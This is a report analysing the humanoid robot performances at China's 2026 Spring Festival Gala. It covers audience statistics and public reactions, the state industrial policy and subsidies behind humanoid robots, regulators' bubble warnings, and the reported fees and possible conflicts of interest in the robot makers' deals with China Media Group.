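The message about industry was plainest in "We Are Made in China", the song MagicLab's robots danced to. European Values' *Chinese New Year Gala*, a commentary from a Czech think tank, gives the song's Chinese title as *Zhizao weilai*, roughly "making the future". The title puns on the ordinary word for manufacturing, also pronounced *zhizao*, by replacing its first character with the one for "intelligence". Both titles suit the robots, which are Chinese products that might one day make other products.

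On the night, though, MagicLab's robots only danced. Human workers had a separate number, a short musical with young champions from the WorldSkills competition (Yang Xiaoning and colleagues, *马年春晚有何"心"意?*, CCTV News, 2026). Galbot's film, in which a robot fetched goods from a shelf like a shop assistant, came closest to showing a robot doing a person's job.

### How the producers and Xinhua explained the acts

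At a press conference on 4 February, CMG promoted the show as "the People's Gala", with the theme "joy, auspiciousness and jubilance", according to CGTN's *CMG holds press conference on 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026). After the broadcast, the producers spoke more directly about the robots.

Yu Lei, the chief director, told Yang and colleagues that her team chose the name WuBOT to mark the act as a sequel to YangBOT. She wanted viewers to see both the continuity of the creative idea and the robot industry's leap forward in a year. Her account is unusually good evidence of intent because she ran the show. The link to YangBOT also explains why the act was so effective, since viewers naturally compared the robots with the shaky dancers of 2025, and by that standard the progress was enormous. The robots would have looked much less impressive if viewers had compared them with a warehouse worker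 or a home carer.

The same interview describes robots moving from "showing off" to "getting into character". Yu said that a robot in a sketch has to enter on time, stand in the right place and pick up its cue at the right speed, and that viewers don't realise how hard this is. She also described her job in political terms, saying in a speech to her team that "the organisation" (a common way of referring to the Party), the people and the times had entrusted them with a heavy responsibility.

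According to the ICCSD digest, "the director", whom it doesn't name, said the gala could be the starting point for a "first year of digital intelligence". The phrase probably translates *yuannian*, an old word for the first year of a reign, which Chinese business writers now use for the start of almost any new era. The remark is more a hope than a forecast, since the director didn't say what would have to happen for a year to qualify.

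Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-industry news service, reports that Yu called the concentration of robots unprecedented and said it was meant to show off China's technological strength.

In a commentary, Xinhua described the gala's advertising as a record of the stages of China's economy, from bicycles and liquor to home appliances and then internet services. Xinhua wrote that robots and AI have now entered this "prime symbolic space" as the engine of "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology.

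Advertising shows which industries have money to spend, and a young industry can have plenty of investors' money before it has many customers. The sequence of advertisers is still somewhat informative, because companies buy publicity when they have something to sell to a mass audience. But bicycles and home appliances were already useful to the families watching, while few of those families would have had much use for a humanoid in February 2026.

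Xinhua also wrote that the performances turned jargon such as "embodied AI" into "a visceral, national experience". This probably best explains why the producers wanted humanoids in particular. Much of China's automation consists of factory arms and software, which are dull to watch on television. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Reuters that humanoids combine several Chinese strengths in one story and are the most "legible" kind of robot for the public and officials. Liu calls the humanoids' appearance a "strategic public event" that brought embodied intelligence to public attention.

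The gala showed national strength more through its robots than through the armed forces. Linda Zhang found that the military got less attention than usual, with one army song and a short clip of the September 2025 military parade. She suggests that the Party may have wanted to emphasise innovation and consumption, or to avoid drawing attention to an army with recent corruption scandals.

### Counting the audience

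Yu Lei invited viewers to "grade the performance", according to Internet Info Agency, but the figures that CMG released count people and clicks.

The best-known audience figure is 677 million viewers by midnight, which Chen Nan (2026) reported for China Daily in *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views*. Thairath Online's *China Media Groups 2026 Chinese New Year Gala Spectacular Attracts 677 Million Viewers* (2026), based on CMG's text, specifies that this is the total across all platforms. The figure measures reach, the number of people who saw at least some of the show, so someone who saw only the robot sketch counts the same as someone who watched for four hours.

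If all these viewers were in China, they would be almost half the population. China Daily's *Spring Festival Gala sees viewership rise nearly 13% to 679m* (2024) reports two million more for the 2024 gala, a year before YangBOT, so the figure was not a record. The robots may have helped to keep the audience huge, but these totals don't show that they enlarged it.

Thairath Online describes the 13.5 billion figure as "views and replay clicks" rather than individual viewers, so one person who replays a clip of WuBOT ten times adds ten to the total. The figure works out at about 20 views for each of the 677 million viewers. Li and colleagues, citing Xinhua's website, give a later cumulative figure of 23.063 billion. Because the count is cumulative, the higher figure doesn't mean that the first was wrong or that more people watched on the night.

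Comparing these counts across years is risky. *北京观察* (2025), a report in the Chinese-language newsletter unknownpod, quotes CCTV's figure of 2.8 billion live and on-demand views online for the 2025 gala. The 2026 figure is nearly five times as large, and it is much more likely that CMG counted more kinds of clicks, such as views of short clips, than that online viewing grew that much in a year.

CMG's numbers for 2024 are just as hard to reconcile. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's *CMG's annual Spring Festival Gala captivates millions worldwide* reports 795 million viewers on new media alone by eight the next morning. An online audience can't be larger than a total audience that includes it, so the 795 million must cover a longer period than the 679 million or count something other than individual people, such as accounts or devices.

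Reuters reports that the 2025 gala drew 79% of live television viewing in China, which is a share of the people watching live television, not of the whole population. This share can rise even as the gala loses viewers. For example, if the live television audience fell from 500 million to 400 million and the gala's audience fell from 350 million to 316 million, its share would rise from 70% to 79%. Li and colleagues report that the gala's share reached a 13-year high in 2026. That confirms its dominance on the night, but it could partly reflect people giving up other live programmes.

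The broadcast also produced 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao, the evening's "AI partner", which helped the announcers between acts. Doubao is an AI assistant from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Linda Zhang notes that viewers who downloaded the app could win prizes, including Unitree robots and drones. Many people will use an app to win a prize without having any opinion about industrial policy, so the number of interactions is weak evidence of support for it.

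None of these figures shows whether the gala changed anyone's mind about robots. Researchers could test this by asking the same people, before and after the show, whether they would let a robot look after a parent or stand beside a child. They would also need a comparison group who hadn't watched, since robots were widely covered in the news that week.

The closest thing to audience research on the 2026 show is Li and colleagues' chart of the words used most often about it on social media. General terms such as "stage" came first, followed closely by "songs" and "dance". "Robot" and "technology" also ranked fairly high, well above words connected with comedy. The robots clearly got people's attention, but the chart doesn't show what viewers thought of them, because it counts praise, complaints and company advertisements alike.

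### Jokes, worries and the missing comedy

Xinmin Evening News quoted mostly admiring online comments, including "too far ahead of its time". One viewer joked that the most improved performer was Cai Ming, who had played a robot in 1996 and now had a real one playing her. Another joked that the robots were tracing a stock chart rather than dancing, which suggests that some viewers saw the acts as publicity for investors. The newspaper's selection of comments is weak evidence of what most people thought, particularly because its article celebrates Chinese technology.

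There was also unease, and Marina Zhang reports that memes about "machines replacing humans" flooded social media. The official answer is that robots will take the jobs people don't want or can't fill. Wang Xingxing told Xinmin Evening News that he hoped robots would do dangerous or exhausting work and raise living standards. Reuters describes the government as betting that automation will make up for an ageing workforce.

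That answer is reasonable for a country that expects to run short of workers, but it doesn't help a graduate who can't find a job now. The luruihai essay complains that the gala left out unemployment, struggling shops and mortgage arrears. It argues that robots and drones let people with hard lives feel that they are winning because the country is moving fast. It compares the gala of the past to a painkiller and today's to a hallucinogen.

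The same author thought the robots were much better than the year before and called them a pleasant surprise. A viewer can evidently enjoy the machines and reject the message, so applause should not be treated as agreement. This fits Xiang's finding that people negotiate with the gala's messages.

Other complaints were about comedy. The essay blames Yu Lei for cutting the spoken acts that once portrayed ordinary people in trouble, such as laid-off workers and families hiding from the birth-control authorities. Robots appeared in one of the six spoken acts that remained, but they can't be the main reason for spoken comedy's decline, because it began years before the first humanoid had a part.

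Whether cross-talk disappeared depends partly on how it is defined. Linda Zhang describes one act, about a young couple who can't put down their phones, as a mixture of sketch and cross-talk. This appears to be "You'll Like It", which Li and colleagues classify as a new type of comedy sketch. It makes fun of the algorithms that keep people scrolling, so the gala did include some mild criticism of AI, alongside repeated promotion of Doubao.

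### After the gala

People could soon see the robots in person. In a Xinhua report, Gong, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a technology fair in Beijing's Haidian district on the third day of the new year, with more than 70 companies and 150 interactive exhibits. Robots performed a "cyber lion dance", and children crowded round them for photographs. One visitor was amazed to find the same robot he had seen on television dancing near his home. According to the ICCSD digest, other robots worked as sellers, poets and musicians. The fair shows that some people wanted a closer look, but its visitors were probably keener on robots than the average viewer.

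After the gala, CMG turned to robots' practical work. In September 2026 it opened the Zhejiang leg of its first Intelligent Robot Application Skills Exhibition in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city. CGTN's *Intelligent robot application skills exhibition opens in E China* (2026) reports more than 60 companies and over 300 robots, compared with four companies at the gala. Such an exhibition can settle doubts about the robots' usefulness only if the organisers let the robots fail in public and publish the failure rates.

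On 25 October CMG announced that Yu Lei would direct the gala for a fifth year in a row. IT Home's *2027 羊年央视春晚总导演公布* (2026) reports that the show is expected to air on 5 February 2027. Wang Lei's *2027羊年央视春晚总导演定了* (2026), written for Beijing Youth Daily, reports that work on it has begun. Some viewers who commented on the news looked forward to more of Yu's traditional Chinese style, while others asked for lighter material closer to ordinary life.

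Neither report mentions robots, but that is only weak evidence that none are planned, because the four companies in the 2026 show didn't start announcing their participation until late January. Yu has described YangBOT and WuBOT as parts of a series, so a third would not be surprising.

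## The industrial policy behind the showcase

When Unitree's team began preparing WuBOT in November 2025, the Chinese government had been promoting humanoid robots for two years and robots in general for much longer. Earlier planners grouped robots by use, Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission. One group was service robots for homes and hospitals, and another was machines for dangerous or military work. The humanoid policy is unusual because planners started with a body shape and then looked for uses.

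### From the 2023 guidance to the Five-Year Plan

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set out this policy in 2023 in *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* ("Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots"). The ministry predicted that humanoids would be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles, and set goals for 2025 and 2027.

By 2025, Chinese companies were to make breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs, secure the supply of core parts, and start batch production of internationally advanced robots. Two or three companies were to gain global influence. By 2027, the country was to have a secure supply chain, an internationally competitive industry, and humanoids at work across the economy, as Xinhua's *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023) also reported.

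These goals contain few numbers, so officials can claim success fairly easily. *Embodied AI*, a report for the German think tank MERICS (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), puts China's 2025 output at 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the world total, which clearly counts as batch production. The goal for parts was harder to reach. One German and two Japanese companies still supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning.

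MIIT told leading companies to form research alliances with universities and encouraged local governments to write their own support measures. It also encouraged industries to open up "application scenarios", meaning specific jobs where companies can try out robots. The suggested uses include guarding important sites, rescue work, car and electronics factories, medicine, housework, farming and logistics. The ministry did not list stage performance, but it did call for robot contests and exhibitions to stimulate innovation.

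Embodied intelligence first appeared in the premier's annual work report, the government's main policy speech to the legislature, on 5 March 2025. Premier Li Qiang promised a mechanism to increase funding for "industries of the future", including embodied AI, biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, according to the Chinese government's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025). He also promised to develop "intelligent robots", AI phones and connected cars. TechNode's *Embodied intelligence appears in government work report for the first time* (2025) reports that more than ten provinces and cities had included embodied intelligence or robots in their own work reports.

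In August 2025, the State Council issued its AI Plus opinions, which set a target penetration rate for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 (State Council, 2025). The devices include phones, computers, cars and home appliances as well as "intelligent robots", so China could meet both targets without deploying any humanoid robots. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planning agency, coordinates the programme, and every region and ministry has to carry it out.

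Eight government bodies gave more specific instructions in January 2026, less than six weeks before the gala. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for pilot bases, training grounds and "benchmark production lines" for humanoid robots, and gives priority to using the robots in typical factory settings. The targets for 2027 include 500 typical application scenarios for AI in manufacturing but do not specify a number of humanoids.

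Li Qiang spoke to the legislature again on 5 March 2026, 17 days after the gala. In his *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2026), he promised mechanisms to "increase funding and share risks" in embodied AI and four other fields. The promise to share risks went further than the previous year's wording. Investors are more willing to back an unproven robot if the state will bear part of the loss, but they may also choose less carefully.

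The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026). The plan classes robotics as an emerging industry and embodied AI as an industry of the future, a category for industries at an earlier stage of development. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a short entry on embodied intelligence that covers coordinated training sites, models that combine the robot's "brain" and "cerebellum", core components, and "the upgrading and commercialization of humanoid robots".

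None of the plan's 20 headline indicators concerns robots, but the plan still matters because lower-level officials have to follow it. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, says in the federation's *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy* that thousands of sectoral and regional plans must now align with it. The national leadership chose the direction, and ministries and cities provide most of the specific figures.

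### Investment funds and subsidies

When a state investment fund buys a share in a company, the company doesn't have to repay the money. The fund makes a profit if the company grows and loses its stake if the company fails. Chang and colleagues report that a national venture capital fund and three regional funds have 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion) to invest over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year for robotics and other emerging technologies.

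State money can also attract private money. In its 2023 guidance, MIIT told officials to use an existing fund for upgrading manufacturing to draw in industrial and financial investors. A private investor may reasonably take a state stake as a sign that a company will get permits, customers and further support. The same signal encourages investors to fund robot companies because the government favors them, regardless of demand for their robots.

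Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of projects to develop automation technology, according to Chang and colleagues, and some discount the purchase of humanoids. The discounts go to customers but help robot makers by making their products cheaper to buy. The January 2026 opinions also encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and AI models.

By a rough calculation, a 30% discount would still leave Chinese humanoids too expensive to be commercially viable. Chang and colleagues give an average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, which the discount would reduce to between 210,000 and 350,000 yuan. They cite an estimate by Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that a robot becomes viable at 160,000 yuan, because it would then pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year.

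The brokerage's threshold assumes that a robot works as well as a person, but UBTech's founder said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient. At that efficiency, a robot working one shift would save 40,000 yuan a year, so it could cost no more than 80,000 yuan if it were to pay for itself in two years. Working two shifts would raise the threshold back to 160,000 yuan, before the cost of electricity and repairs. Subsidies can help companies through a few years of high prices, but the robots still have to become cheaper and better.

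### Shanghai's programme

Shanghai has one of the most ambitious city programmes. Under its plan of 6 August 2025, described in the Shanghai government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025), the city aims to attract 100 leading companies, open 100 application scenarios and promote 100 globally competitive products by 2027. It also wants the industry's core output to exceed 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, by then.

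Humanoids alone could hardly account for that much output. At the average prices above, 50 billion yuan would buy 100,000 to 167,000 of them, roughly eight to thirteen times what China made in 2025. Shanghai must therefore be relying on components, software and robots of other shapes, or on a very steep rise in humanoid production. If the 100 leading companies produced all the output, they would have to average 500 million yuan each.

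Shanghai supports companies at several stages. A startup there can use data from a large local training centre and test its robot at an innovation and testing centre. It could then find its first customer through the planned application scenarios. The leader of Humanoid Robotics (Shanghai), a state-backed development company, also helps run the committee that writes standards for humanoids, which gives the city a say in national rules.

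Other cities have similar ambitions. In April 2025, the industry bureau of Dongguan, a manufacturing city in southern China, set a target of more than 100 billion yuan in revenue by 2027, twice Shanghai's figure. Dongguan's plan covers more than 1,000 companies in "intelligent robots", including makers of ordinary industrial robots, so the two targets can't be used to compare the cities' humanoid industries.

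These programmes give each city a reason to support its own robot makers, even if the national market has room for only a few. A mayor gets credit for a new local factory, but the resulting glut affects the whole country. Local governments' targets probably explain much of the overcrowding that national planners later complained about.

### Public purchasing and training data

The government can also create demand. The AI Plus opinions call for fuller use of public procurement, and Li asked state-owned companies to take the lead in providing settings where the technology can be used. A state company that lets a robot work in its warehouse gives the maker a place to find faults, a well-known customer to cite to other buyers, and possibly an order.

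In June 2026 MIIT and the state assets regulator, which supervises state-owned companies, turned this idea into a campaign. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) reports that they want humanoids and similar products in routine use in representative settings by the end of the year. They intend the campaign to produce more than 100 high-value application scenarios. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the agencies also want the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000.

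Ten thousand robots is close to all of China's 2025 output, so the campaign could make a big difference to manufacturers. But the capacity to deploy that many doesn't commit anyone to buying them. State companies may also take robots to please their supervisors and then leave them unused. The number still working after a year, without further subsidy, would be better evidence of demand than the number delivered.

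Training centres buy robots and supply the data used to train them. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but no comparable collection exists of robots handling objects, so someone has to make real robots repeat tasks and record data from their cameras and joints. Chang and colleagues report that large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate this data for startups, which could not easily afford to collect it themselves.

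This is the policy instrument most relevant to generalisation, which the gala did not test, because varied training data is one of the main ways to achieve it. The Five-Year Plan calls for coordinated training sites, which suggests that the planners understand this. But data alone may not be enough, particularly if every centre records the same tasks on similar tables.

The centres also make the sales figures harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues list training centres and research laboratories first among the main users of the humanoids made in 2025. A robot in a training centre counts as a sale, but it is used to help develop robots. If the government funds the centres and the centres buy the robots, rising sales may reflect government spending and give little evidence that factories find humanoids useful.

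### Standards and the stock market

Standards affect what customers will buy, though they don't give companies money directly. A common test lets a factory compare two robots without relying on videos. Common connectors let a robot maker buy hands or sensors from several suppliers, which usually lowers the price. Safety standards can reassure a buyer worried about putting a 70-kilogram machine next to an employee.

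MIIT published a proposed list of 65 members for a humanoid standards committee in November 2025. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the Shanghai robot maker Agibot, became deputy chairs. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Military-Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, the other deputies are the committee's secretary-general, who comes from an organisation under the ministry, and the leaders of two state-backed regional robot centres.

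Companies often help write technical standards because they know the products best, but they may choose tests that suit their own robots. For example, a committee could give more weight to balance and speed, at which Unitree excels, than to sorting unfamiliar objects. Nothing suggests that Wang or Peng has done this, but outsiders should check what the tests measure before treating a high grade as proof that a robot is useful.

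A company that lists its shares can raise money from the public, and its early backers can eventually sell their shares and fund other startups. The prospect of selling makes them more willing to invest in the first place. MIIT's 2023 guidance supported listings by leading humanoid companies, and in March 2026 Li promised permanent fast-track channels for technology companies developing core technologies in key fields. Unitree has already sought to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. A quick listing also passes the risk to ordinary shareholders sooner, possibly before anyone knows how large the market for the company's products is.

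### Workers, productivity and rivalry

The government's most familiar reason for supporting robots is the ageing population. The Five-Year Plan lists demographic change among the country's challenges, and Chang and colleagues attribute China's robot expansion partly to a growing labour shortage and rising wages. The AI Plus opinions recommend AI for elderly care and for jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

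According to the plan, China's economy grew by 5% in 2025 while labour productivity, or output per worker, grew by 6.1%, which implies that the number of workers fell by roughly 1%. The plan requires productivity to keep growing faster than the economy until 2030, which implies that the workforce will continue to shrink. Each remaining worker will then have to produce more for the economy to grow.

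This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for humanoids, which made up only about 2% of the country's robot output in 2025. A humanoid makes sense where an employer needs one machine to do many jobs in a place built for people. If the task never changes, a fixed arm is usually cheaper and more reliable.

The same page of the Five-Year Plan that mentions demographic change also acknowledges "considerable pressure" on employment and income growth. Robots that replace factory workers would add to that pressure unless new jobs suited the workers they displaced. Chang and colleagues conclude that the government knows the risks to employment and has decided that faster adoption is worth them.

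The official texts are less direct about the United States. MIIT called humanoids a new high ground of technological competition, and the Five-Year Plan refers to intensifying "major-country rivalry" without naming a rival in that passage. The plan's repeated emphasis on self-reliance also suggests concern about rivalry, since foreign governments can cut off parts or chips that China doesn't make itself.

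A Chinese ranking cited by Chang and colleagues gives Japan an A for key parts such as motors and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. For computing and data processing, American companies get an A, ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese humanoid makers also depend heavily on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. The policy therefore has to protect a lead in manufacturing while catching up in computing and software. Military uses are another reason for interest in the robots. Chang and colleagues note that many robot companies try to keep their distance from defence work but may find this increasingly difficult.

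Xi Jinping has shown his support in person. Wang Xingxing attended Xi's symposium for private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, about three weeks after YangBOT. According to Reuters, Xi met five robotics startup founders in the year before the 2026 gala, compared with four from electric vehicles and four from semiconductors. Robotics was a far smaller industry than the other two, so equal attention was a considerable favour, although the numbers are small and guests can be invited for many reasons. Local officials and state banks notice whom Xi meets, and may then find it easier to approve a loan or a factory.

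### The planners' warning

On 27 November 2025 the NDRC warned that the industry might be forming a bubble. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that many of the robots were very similar. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that she wanted to stop these similar robots from flooding the market and squeezing out real research, and calls the warning a rare official expression of concern.

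If dozens of companies sell nearly the same robot, they have to compete on price, which lowers profits and leaves less money for research. Good engineers are also spread across companies that are all solving the same problem. AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) also cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that production capacity was growing without actual orders.

Having many robot companies can be useful, because nobody can reliably pick the best design in advance. China had a great many electric-car companies before a smaller number became world leaders, and those that failed trained engineers and suppliers whom the survivors could use. But this argument holds only if the companies are trying different things, and Li Chao complained that they were not.

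Government policy may have contributed to the similarity. MIIT's 2023 guidance called for a common basic humanoid that companies could adapt for different jobs. Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots* reports that state-supported centres have since developed open reference robots called Qinglong and Tiangong and an operating system called Kaiwu. A startup that uses them doesn't have to design everything itself, but this also makes it much easier to launch another ordinary humanoid.

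### What regulators did next

Regulators have mostly responded by continuing to support the industry while organising it more closely, mainly through standards. MIIT had published its list of committee members three days before the warning, so it was evidently already planning standards. On 3 March 2026, about two weeks after the gala, the authorities released the first national standard system for humanoids and embodied intelligence. A University of Technology Sydney commentary describes it as covering everything from computing and limbs to safety and ethics (UTS, 2026).

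MIIT followed with a more detailed draft on 25 August. It proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice. Each robot would have a unique identifier and be graded on its abilities using standard methods. Xinhua reports that the draft also covers how well robots cope with industrial settings, where reflections and dust can interfere with their sensors and continuous work wears out their parts. The public comment period closed on 23 September.

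The grading system could let buyers compare two robots on the same task and make it harder for a company with an ordinary product to attract money with a good video. The draft defines humanoids as machines that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". The tests will have to settle whether this includes carrying out a planned routine, which also matters for the claim that WuBOT was "fully autonomous".

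In his 2026 work report, Li also promised tougher action against "rat race competition", in which companies cut prices and expand until hardly anyone makes a profit. The methods, which apply to the whole economy, include production controls, standards, quality checks and enforcement of pricing law. The published measures for humanoids mostly concern quality and use, and do not cap the number of companies.

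The ministries also emphasize different things. At a briefing on 20 July 2026, MIIT reported that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total. The ministry presented this as progress, but a planner worried that the robots are too similar could see it as part of the problem.

Li Chao warned robot makers again on 28 August, telling them to find their own strengths and avoid blind expansion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality*. A second warning after nine months suggests that the rush had not ended. At the same briefing, she praised the "astonishing" progress at that month's World Humanoid Robot Games and promised more help, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). The NDRC will build a system for collecting data from real robots,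 support several approaches to robot AI and encourage companies to open their workplaces for training.

The warning and the new support are less contradictory than they seem, because the planners want fewer copies of existing robots and more work on the abilities that robots lack. Shared data could help develop those abilities, but it could also keep weak companies in business. A local official who has promised a robot industry by 2027 will probably focus more on the new support than on the warning. Arcesati cautions in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the leadership's enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee success.

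### Did the gala lead policy or follow it?

The order of events in 2025 could suggest that the gala influenced policy. YangBOT appeared at the gala on 28 January, Wang Xingxing met Xi on 17 February, and embodied intelligence entered the national work report on 5 March. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* lists the dancing robots among the landmark moments that preceded the work report.

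The dance is very unlikely to have created the policy, though it may have made robots more popular in Beijing and helped Wang's standing. MIIT had already published its humanoid guidance in 2023, and the AI Plus programme had been in the work report since 2024. Officials also spend months drafting the report.

The 2026 gala followed policy even more clearly. The State Council had issued its AI Plus opinions six months earlier, and the eight government bodies had just called for humanoid production lines. The Party's Central Committee had settled the outline of the Five-Year Plan in 2025, and the legislature's approval was not in doubt. Viewers could learn from the gala that the leadership valued robots, which the policy documents had already made clear, but not how the policy dealt with risk-sharing, training centres or standards.

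The gala was better suited to recruiting support for the AI Plus programme than to announcing something new. The AI Plus opinions end with an instruction to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" and build a broad social consensus behind the programme. The Central Propaganda Department, which directs CMG, is the natural body to carry that out. The opinions don't mention the gala, and no published order connects the two, so the gala's role in this effort is an inference from the chain of command and the content of the show.

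The programme needed support from people outside the legislature. Managers at state companies have to let awkward new machines into working warehouses, parents have to think robotics is a sensible degree, and families have to accept robots near elderly relatives. A live show can do much more than a planning document to make these people willing to try.

The gala probably also encouraged the investors and mayors whom the NDRC was trying to restrain. It showed them athletic robots from four companies but gave no information about prices, orders or failure rates. The robots' bodies looked best on stage, but the planners wanted money to move from similar bodies to better "brains".

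## What the robot makers paid and what they gained

The four companies appeared under commercial deals with China Media Group (CMG), which sold them titles as well as stage time. The reported prices come from the press, not from CMG or the companies, and some are only rumours.

### Vetting, rehearsals and titles

The companies announced their partnerships within days of each other, starting in late January 2026, and each company had its own title. Gasgoo's *Fourth Robotics Company for 2026 Spring Festival Gala Revealed* mentions an "Intelligent Robot Strategic Partner" and a "Designated Embodied Large Model Robot", and reports that the industry was most interested in who would become "Humanoid Robot Partner". In its press release, Unitree called itself the gala's "official robot partner".

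CMG divided robotics into narrow categories and sold places to four rivals, whereas sponsors of a sports tournament often pay to keep their competitors out. Each company got its own title but little exclusivity, because few viewers could have explained how an intelligent robot partner differs from a humanoid one.

Caixin Global's *China’s Robot-Makers Rush to Clinch Spring Festival Gala Spotlight* (2026) describes gruelling rehearsals and invasive background checks. An employee of one company said staff were working around the clock at the venue on adjustments and code changes. Companies spent this staff time on top of any fee. Unitree had only 516 employees at the end of 2025, 184 of them in research and development, according to its stock market listing prospectus (2026). Engineers who worked on WuBOT between November and February were unavailable for other projects.

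Caixin also reports that robot makers in earlier galas paid no direct fee, but could not call themselves partners or use the gala's trademark in advertising. If so, the companies in the 2026 gala were paying partly for the right to advertise their appearance.

This detail and most of Caixin's figures come from AI-generated summaries published with its articles, which contain mistakes. The summary of Caixin Global's *At China’s Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026) dates the show to 2024 and gives Unitree's 2024 revenue as 1 billion yuan, rather than the 393 million in the prospectus. The figures are useful leads but need support from other sources.

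### What a place on the programme cost

Sixth Tone's *China’s Robot Makers Pay Millions for Spring Festival Gala Stage* (2026) gives a range of prices, which it attributes to Chinese media. The following list combines these prices with figures from Caixin and Gasgoo.

| What the company bought | Reported price (yuan) | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stage performance | 60 to 100 million | Sixth Tone, citing Chinese media | Unconfirmed |
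| A single robot act | More than 100 million, possibly with some fees paid in equity | Caixin Global | Unconfirmed |
| A place on the show, by bidding | 100 million | Gasgoo | Rumour, according to Gasgoo |
| Product placement | 17 to 44 million | Sixth Tone, citing Chinese media | Unconfirmed |
| An advertising package | 16.99 to 59.99 million | Caixin Global | Unconfirmed |

All three outlets give the figure of 100 million yuan, about $14.5 million, but they may have taken it from the same rumour. The advertising prices are more convincing because amounts such as 16.99 million look as if they came from a price list.

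Comments from two companies that stayed away are indirect evidence that the price was high. UBTech, which had appeared four times, told Caixin that the cost was too high and that as a listed company it put research first. Agibot also said that its budget was better spent on research than on the gala's expensive advertising. Both companies probably had a good idea of the price, but preferring research is also a flattering reason to give for being absent.

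A fee of 100 million yuan works out at about 0.15 yuan for each of the 677 million viewers that CMG reported. That is cheap for reaching a mass audience, but very few of those viewers were likely to buy a robot. Galbot's wheeled robot costs 699,700 yuan on the shopping site JD.com, so the fee would equal the price of about 143 of them. Noetix sells its small Bumi for 9,998 yuan and would have to sell about 10,000 to take in 100 million yuan, before subtracting production costs. Its founder, Jiang Zheyuan, told Zheng after the show that the company had orders for a few thousand robots.

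Ordinary sales could therefore hardly have justified the price for Noetix in the short term. Kang Yu, who manages the board office of the investment company Shoucheng Holdings, acknowledged to Caixin that the spending was expensive but said that a young industry needs visibility to win the trust of partners and consumers. Shoucheng has invested in Unitree and Noetix, so Kang had an interest in defending their decision, but his explanation is sensible, since a hotel manager is unlikely to order from a robot maker they have never heard of.

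### CMG's investments in two of the performers

Caixin reports that CMG's media convergence fund took part in Noetix's 300 million yuan financing round in October 2025 and in Galbot's $300 million round that December. This report has no other source for the investments, and the size of the fund's stakes is unclear. If Caixin is right, CMG had a conflict of interest, because it chose the performers, charged them for appearing, and could profit if the publicity made two of them more valuable.

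The conflict of interest extends to news coverage as well as the selection of acts. CMG's news channels covered the robots before and after the show, mostly with praise, and an editor who knows about the stake has a reason to avoid awkward questions about them. If Noetix paid CMG 100 million yuan, an amount equal to a third of the October round went back to the group whose fund had contributed to it.

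None of this shows that the fund influenced the choice of companies. Unitree and MagicLab also got places, and Caixin mentions no CMG investment in either. Unitree's prospectus names more than 40 direct shareholders, none identifiable as a CMG fund. Galbot and Noetix were strong candidates anyway. Galbot's December funding round valued it at $3 billion, and Noetix had done well in the robot half-marathon. But a conflict of interest exists even if nobody acts on it, and the usual remedy is disclosure. CMG could publish the fund's holdings and explain how it chose the companies.

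Payment in equity would create the same problem by making CMG a shareholder in a company it was promoting. Unitree did not pay in new shares. It had 364,017,906 shares both after a capital increase in June 2025 and when it published its prospectus in May 2026. The other three companies had not listed by the time of the gala, so outsiders can't check their accounts in the same way.

### How a Shanghai district paid for a different gala

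One of CMG's co-production contracts is public, though it is for a different programme. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, agreed to pay 10 million yuan towards the "2026 China AI Gala", which CMG organised with the national internet regulator and the Shanghai government. The contract appeared on Shanghai's government procurement website, where a private company that buys a place on a show has no reason to publish its terms.

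The joint production contract (2026) describes the programme as publicity for the AI industry that will display the achievements of China and Shanghai and help Xuhui district become a national centre for AI. The district pays half after signing and half after the broadcast. CMG organises the production, spends the money under its own rules and has the final say over what it broadcasts. The district is named in the closing credits.

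The two sides formally share the copyright, but CMG keeps every right that the contract does not expressly give to the district. For one year, Xuhui can post up to five clips of at most five minutes each on its social media accounts, but it can't re-edit them. Both parties must keep the contract's contents confidential indefinitely, except where the law or the authorities require disclosure.

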